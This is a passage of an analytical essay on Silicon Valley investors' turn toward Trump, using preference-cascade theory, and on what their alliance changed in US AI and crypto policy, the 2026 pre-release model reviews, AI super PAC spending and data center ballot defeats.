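Weber (2026), in *‘Change the World’ idealism is dying in Silicon Valley*, recalls that Andreessen's list of enemies included "tech ethics" and "trust and safety", the industry's name for policing abuse on its platforms. Andreessen also wrote that techno-optimists could be on the left or the right. So he, like Pliego, had described a common opponent before he had a candidate to support.

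### Changing minds, speaking up and switching sides

People who talk about a "vibe shift" may mean that people in technology changed their minds, or that they had held right-leaning views for years and now dared to voice them. John Ganz, a critic of the idea, argues in Unpopular Front's *Vibes Cartel* that very rich men with control over the media changed sides, and that commentators then announced a cultural shift as though it had simply happened.

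Sacks was betting that Trump had hidden support in Silicon Valley. A week before his June 2024 fundraiser, he said on *All-In* that it might "create a preference cascade, where all of a sudden it becomes acceptable" to admit the truth. The idea comes from the economist Timur Kuran, who set it out at length in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) and also coined "preference falsification", the phrase Sacks has used about the Valley. In Kuran's account, people weigh the relief of being honest against the damage to their reputation, and that damage shrinks as more people speak up. A regime or an orthodoxy can therefore look solid until shortly before it collapses, as the communist governments of Eastern Europe did in 1989.

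The sociologist Mark Granovetter had worked out the arithmetic in 1978, using riots as his main example. Suppose ten founders, A to J, all privately prefer Trump, but each will endorse him only after a certain number of the others have. That number is the founder's threshold.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Final endorsements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
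| A stops waiting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| A stops waiting, but C is warier | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 2 |

At first everyone is waiting for someone else. Then something, perhaps an assassination attempt, prompts A to endorse Trump without waiting. One endorsement is enough for B to follow, two are enough for C, and so on until all ten have endorsed him. A reporter would see the number of endorsements go from zero to ten within days, although nobody's opinion of Trump has changed.

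In the last row, C wants to see three endorsements instead of two. A and B endorse, but C and D are both waiting for a third, so the chain stops. The same reporter would now describe A and B as eccentrics, even though all ten founders still agree with each other.

This resembles what happened in July 2024. Sacks urged others on with "Come on in, the water's warm", and Horowitz apologized to his mother on the podcast where he endorsed Trump, as the Los Angeles Times' *Why some Silicon Valley investors are backing the Trump-Vance campaign* (2024) reported. Both remarks make sense only if people still expected to suffer socially for supporting Trump.

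But a cascade doesn't show that the people who join it are sincere. Founder J might privately prefer Harris and endorse Trump only to avoid being the one founder without an ally in the White House. J's threshold would still be nine, so the table would look the same.

### Did anyone change their mind?

Two observers, neither of them neutral, gave different accounts of the Valley's politics. Reid Hoffman, the Democratic donor, told *WIRED* that Trump's supporters there had only become "louder". Michael Gibson, an investor and former vice president of the Thiel Foundation, told *The Atlantic* in October 2024 that a vibe shift was under way.

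Hoffman was right about some of them. The Information wrote in June 2024 that Andreessen and Palihapitiya had made their leanings clear long before newspapers presented them as new converts. But "louder" doesn't describe former Clinton supporters like Andreessen and Sacks, or Shaun Maguire of the venture firm Sequoia, who also backed her in 2016, according to Fortune (2024).

Sacks's shift is the easiest to trace, because he talked about politics on a podcast for years. After Facebook and Twitter banned Trump in January 2021, Sacks stopped condemning Trump over the Capitol attack and instead denounced censorship by "Big Tech oligarchs". Later he took up immigration and the war in Ukraine. He seems to have changed his mind gradually, though Packer, who has followed him since 2011, writes that his position "always happens to coincide with his benefit".

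Andreessen also says he changed his mind. He describes an unwritten "Deal" in which technology founders supported Democrats and good causes, and in return were admired and left alone. In his account, young progressive employees broke the Deal, and then Biden's officials did too. Semafor reported in 2025 that he and other investors had argued about politics for years in private group chats, which moved to the right. That supports his account, since he had less to gain by posing in private. But a former Biden official told Packer that Andreessen "needed a conversion story".

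The evidence that speech became safer is reasonably good. In June 2024 Alexandr Wang, who ran the AI company Scale AI, announced that he wouldn't consider race or sex in hiring. Solana noted that Wang received loud support, while critical articles took almost two weeks to appear and then drew mockery. Solana thought the same critics would probably have forced Wang out in 2020. But Wang's case is a weaker test than Damore's, because Wang was the boss. A better test would be an ordinary engineer who says something similar at a company whose managers disagree.

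After the election, it became harder to tell whether executives supported Trump out of belief or calculation. Reboot's *Macrodoses #5* (2024) points out that Jeff Bezos and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, congratulated Trump warmly, although Trump had recently called Google "a whole rigged deal". The venture capitalist David Hornik says in *I Thought I Knew Silicon Valley. I Was Wrong* that "everyone in the business world fears repercussions" from a vindictive administration. If he's right, preference falsification may have changed direction, with some executives now hiding their dislike of Trump. Praise for Trump in 2025 is therefore much weaker evidence of a change of heart than an endorsement in early July 2024.

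### What surveys can and can't settle

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, replied to Cowen in Programmable Mutter's *What Should We Do With Vibes-Based Analysis?* He argued that elites use vibes as weapons in fights with each other, and that vibes are poor evidence of what the public thinks. Read made a similar point in *The "is Twitter real?" election*. He thought much of Cowen's list was true only "on Twitter", which reflects the views of people in media, finance and technology and where the mood changes every few days.

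Read went too far with one of his examples, the falling prestige of universities. Gallup found that the share of Americans with high confidence in higher education fell from 57% in 2015 to 36% in 2023. Opinion on immigration changed even faster. The share who wanted less immigration rose from 41% in 2023 to 55% in 2024, then fell to 30% in 2025. So part of the public moved toward Trump's position on one of his main issues, then moved back during his first months in office. There is less evidence that the public adopted accelerationism. Weber wrote in May 2026 that polls showed little trust in the technology industry and widespread fear of AI.

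There is much less evidence about technology workers. Ann Skeet, who studies business ethics at Santa Clara University, told Fortune (2025) that there was "a real gap" between the Valley's leaders and their employees. The donation records also suggest a gap. But no public poll seems to have tracked technology workers' political views from 2024 to 2026.

To find out whether founders changed their minds, someone would have to ask the same people the same questions anonymously over several years. Broockman and colleagues' 2017 survey would be a good starting point, but there doesn't seem to be a published follow-up.

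A list experiment could show how many people were hiding their views. Researchers give half the respondents four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus "I want Trump to win", and ask only how many they agree with. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, about 30% want Trump to win, although nobody has had to admit it. If only 15% say so when asked directly, about half of his supporters are hiding their support. Running the list experiment and asking the direct question in both 2022 and 2025 would have shown whether support grew or people became more honest about it.

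Surveys are less useful for identifying people who switched sides for advantage, because those people have a reason to lie, even to themselves. Their later behavior is a better guide. They should drift away when Trump can no longer do much to help or harm them, while real converts should stay even when it puts them at a disadvantage.

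## What did the alliance change in AI policy, and has it lasted?

A month after the election, on December 5, 2024, Trump named David Sacks his adviser on AI and crypto. Others from his circle soon joined the government, and for a year the investors got most of what they had asked for. In 2026 the administration started reviewing new AI models before release, and then voters turned against the industry's data centers.

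### Who got jobs

Sacks was a "special government employee", which limited him to 130 days of work a year and allowed him to stay at Craft Ventures. According to a White House ethics memo from March 2025, he and the firm had sold more than $200 million in crypto-related holdings. The *New York Times* counted 708 technology investments he still had that November, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied that he was profiting from the job.

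Sriram Krishnan left a16z to become the White House's senior policy adviser on AI. Scott Kupor, a16z's managing partner, took over the agency that manages the federal workforce. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, was once Peter Thiel's chief of staff. But he was also chief technology officer in Trump's first term, and might well have returned without the alliance.

Vice President Vance made the Little Tech argument at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said the future of AI wouldn't "be won by hand-wringing about safety" and warned that big incumbents may ask for safety rules to protect themselves.

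### What they asked for and what they got

| Request | What happened in 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal the Biden AI order | Trump revoked it on January 20. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told agencies to undo what they had done under it. | Won |
| Go easy on AI startups and open models | The AI Action Plan of July 23 backs open models and tells agencies to look for rules that slow AI down. | Won |
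| End the crypto crackdown | The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase in February. In July Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which sets rules for digital tokens tied to the dollar. A broader crypto bill passed the House but not the Senate. | Won |
| No tax on unrealized gains | The idea left office with Biden. Congress also enlarged a tax break for people who sell startup shares. | Won |
| Buy weapons from new companies | In April Trump told the Pentagon to prefer commercial products and faster contracts. | Won |
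| Let big companies buy startups | The Federal Trade Commission kept Biden's merger guidelines but settled more cases. | Mixed |
| Stop states from regulating AI | The Senate removed a ban on state AI laws by 99–1 in July. Trump signed an order against such laws in December. | Mixed |
| More high-skilled immigration | In September Trump put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers. | Lost |

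State laws weren't among the six complaints in *The Little Tech Agenda*, but California's SB 1047 had alarmed the same investors. By 2025 they wanted Congress to override state laws, which lawyers call preemption.

The December order is weaker than preemption, because a president can't cancel a state law. Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. In November 2026 the industry's main super PAC was still campaigning for a national rulebook.

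The visa fee probably hurts startups most, because few of them can spare $100,000 for one engineer. The immigration service later reduced the harm by exempting most people already in the country on another visa, such as foreign students.

### How much did the tech figures cause?

The repeal of the Biden AI order is the weakest evidence of their influence, because almost any Republican president would have repealed it. Trump had promised to cancel it at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, seven months before Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed him, and the Republican platform repeated the promise. The order was one of 78 Biden actions that he revoked with a single signature.

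Crypto is harder to judge. Trump called Bitcoin a scam in 2021 but courted its owners in 2024. The industry's donations may have changed his mind, or his family's entry into the crypto business in September 2024 may have. The GENIUS Act also passed with many Democratic votes. Sacks's job doesn't easily explain those votes, but the crypto super PAC Fairshake's spending on both parties might.

Their influence is easier to see in the details. Sacks and Kratsios were two of the three officials who signed the AI Action Plan, and Trump announced it at an event that the *All-In* podcast co-hosted. The plan supports open models, which a16z has long advocated, while the 2024 platform promised nothing so specific. In the December order, Trump gave Sacks a say in which state laws to challenge and asked him and Kratsios to draft a bill for Congress.

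Many of the gains went to large companies. Apart from the tax break on startup shares, "little tech" is a poor description of who benefited from the 2025 policies. On his second day in office, Trump stood beside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank as they announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers. In July he ordered faster permits for data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power or cost at least $500 million, which leaves out nearly every startup. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, won back permission to sell one of its chips in China, then agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. These gains don't show that the investors failed, since a16z owns shares in OpenAI as well as in small companies.

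### The populists

Many of Trump's longtime supporters distrusted the newcomers. The first fight was over Krishnan's appointment in December 2024, when right-wing activists attacked him for wanting to lift limits on green cards for skilled workers. Musk and Sacks defended him. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and the host of a popular podcast, opposed them and wanted to end the H-1B visa program. Trump sided with Musk that month, but the following September he imposed the $100,000 H-1B fee.

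The populists also helped defeat the ban on state AI laws. House Republicans had put a ten-year version into Trump's tax bill, which passed the House by one vote in May 2025. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Trump loyalist, said afterward that she hadn't known the ban was in the bill and would have voted no if she had, which would have defeated the bill. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Bannon opposed the ban, and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer close to Trump, campaigned against it on Bannon's show. Seventeen Republican governors asked the Senate to remove it.

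Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI copies of their voices, agreed to a five-year version of the ban with exceptions, but backed out a day later. The Senate then voted 99–1 to remove the ban. Opposition was weaker than that count suggests, since even Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had lost. Still, Sacks and lobbyists for some of the largest technology companies had wanted the ban, and they couldn't keep enough Republican votes for it.

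Hawley went further that September, when he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to submit them to the Energy Department for testing before release. This was a much stronger requirement than any in the Biden AI order.

By 2026 the dispute had moved to data centers. Amy Kremer, who helped organize the rally before the January 6 attack, had become one of the best-known conservative critics of AI, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026). In September a sitting member of the Republican National Committee broke with Trump on the issue (Talcott, *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*, 2026), and a bus tour against data centers was heading for the key midterm states.

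### Musk's break with Trump

Musk spent the first months of 2025 running the Department of Government Efficiency, which cut federal staff and spending. He left at the end of May and within days called Trump's tax bill a "disgusting abomination" because it would add to the national debt. In a public fight on June 5, Musk said Trump would have lost the election without him, and Trump suggested canceling government contracts with Musk's companies. In July Musk announced a new political party, but it never materialized.

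The quarrel between Musk and Trump involved the debt, the end of tax credits for electric cars and Trump's decision to drop Musk's choice to run NASA. AI policy had little to do with it. Sacks and Andreessen stayed with Trump throughout. Musk was speaking to Trump again by September 2025, and he spent $446 million on electing Republicans in the midterms, according to a *Guardian* column quoted in The Week's *Tech oligarchs* (2026). That is about $150 million more than he spent in 2024.

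### Mythos and the return of government review

The most serious policy dispute inside the alliance started with Mythos, a model Anthropic had in the spring of 2026 that was unusually good at finding security holes in software. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that Mythos worried White House officials enough that they considered reviewing the most advanced models before release.

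Sacks had left the White House by then, but he still had direct access to Trump and co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, where Andreessen and Mark Zuckerberg also sit. The first plan was for a 90-day review. Sacks and industry leaders argued that three months was too long in AI and would help China catch up, and Trump weakened the plan. The order he signed in June asks companies to voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before release. This is the best evidence that the tech figures changed a decision, because the original plan is known and was weakened after they objected. Officials may have had other reasons to retreat, but there is no comparable evidence for the policies of 2025.

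Legal scholars and advocates disagreed about what was wrong with the order. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thought it laid the groundwork for sensible oversight but should have been mandatory. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) objected that it relied on broad presidential discretion and avoided the normal rulemaking process and its checks on officials.

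Heath's worry looked justified within a week. On June 12 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, using export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners. A model sold over the internet has foreign users. The models came back on July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI at first limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6. The order explicitly says it creates no licensing requirement, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

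In June 2026 Anthropic faced a measure harsher than anything Biden had imposed on AI developers, whom he had only required to report to the government. It came from a president whom Andreessen and Horowitz had supported partly to escape AI regulation. The measure also resembled what they had complained about in crypto, where they said officials enforced rules nobody could read. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the administration hasn't published its framework for reviewing models and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued for information about it. By the end of June, some people in the industry wanted Biden-style regulation back, according to *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026).

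In the known cases, the June measures applied to two of the largest developers and spared startups, as the investors could fairly point out. But the investors opposed the Biden AI order even though it would also have spared nearly all startups.

In September the administration moved back toward its earlier position. A former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had called for a pause in AI development, and his warnings spread quickly in Washington. Trump phoned into the *All-In* podcast's conference and called fears of an AI catastrophe a "hoax". On September 29 he hosted the heads of the big AI companies at the White House to sign a voluntary safety pact. Under the 308-word pact, advanced labs should follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own work, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). Trump called it "almost a constitution",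 but David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, said it was "no substitute for hard law".

The pact delighted founders and investors at San Francisco's Tech Week, where a16z organized many of the events. But it didn't settle what had happened to Anthropic. The review framework was still unpublished two weeks later, when Conner's article came out, and the voluntary pact doesn't prevent the Commerce Department from using export controls again.

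### Money in the midterms

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Its main opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of it went to elections (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

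AI super PACs spent $79 million on contests for 68 House and Senate seats. The biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so his defeat did not give Leading the Future a nominee who shared its views.

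After that, the networks became cautious. Sledge found in the week before the election that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest such expenditure was $4.8 million from Leading the Future for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman, whose company's president was paying for much of this spending, had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

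Crypto money did little better in competitive races. Fairshake boasted of winning 86 of its 93 races, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that most of those candidates would have won anyway, and that about half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent backed losing candidates. Sherrod Brown of Ohio won his Senate race even though the industry spent $64 million to defeat him.

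The midterm results show less than Public First claimed when it called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Stan notes that most Republicans backed by either network lost, including those Public First supported. Democrats took both houses of Congress, and a president's party usually loses seats in midterms regardless of AI.

### Data centers on the ballot

The local votes on data centers are better evidence, because people were voting on the buildings themselves. The industry lost 40 of 41 ballot measures across ten states, 21 of them in Ohio (Stanciuc 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). In the Ohio city of Piqua, where Meta plans a huge data center, residents removed the mayor and two commissioners who had supported it. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt new data centers until the state passed laws on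 their use of water and power. In September, Abbott had himself told regulators to stop issuing permits, which suggests that he saw the electoral risk.

The 41 places aren't a random sample, since measures like these get on the ballot where opponents are already organized. But an NBC exit poll also found that 76% of voters would oppose a new data center in their community, and 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The second figure is less reliable, because people readily agree that an issue matters when a pollster names it.

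*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters worried about electricity costs and local control. Those worries would remain even if every model were perfectly safe, so opposing a data center isn't the same as wanting AI regulated. The distinction may not matter much for the alliance, because Trump had tied himself to building AI as fast as possible, and data centers were the part of that effort voters could see. Democrats in Texas also attacked the tax breaks. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimate that the state's sales-tax exemption for data centers is approaching $3.3 billion.

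### Durable, or in revolt?

In September, Basu called the alliance between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley "remarkably durable". Seven weeks later, the *Washington Post* reported that Trump's tech allies faced a revolt within their own industry and that some leaders were plotting "a dramatic shift in strategy" (quoted in Political Wire, *Silicon Valley’s Trump-Era Playbook Is Falling Apart*, 2026).

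The election explains part of the difference, but the two reports also describe different people. Basu wrote about Sacks, Andreessen and the investors around *All-In*, who have seats on Trump's council and agree with him about AI. The *Post* wrote about the wider industry, most of which had never supported him and now has to deal with a Democratic Congress.

The best-known people backing away after the midterms are mostly business leaders who had dealt with Trump as president. Jeff Bezos now says he has "worked with every president since" Clinton. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, calls himself a lifelong Democrat. Musk, the one major 2024 endorser among them, said he is "not MAGA". *The Week* collects these remarks from mostly hostile columnists, but *How tech leaders have responded to the midterm elections* (Zimmermann, 2026), in the conservative *Washington Examiner*, also counts Musk among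 the executives cooling on Trump. Democrats plan to investigate whether donations to Trump bought favors, which gives all these executives a reason to sound neutral, whatever they think.

Trump hasn't cooled toward Silicon Valley in return. In November Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy, and Bannon demanded an end to all chip sales to China. But Trump called Huang a "Legend", according to *MAGA figures hope Jensen Huang's spy scandal finally breaks Trump's embrace* (Curi, 2026). Huang's supporters were lobbying the White House to help him get his job back.
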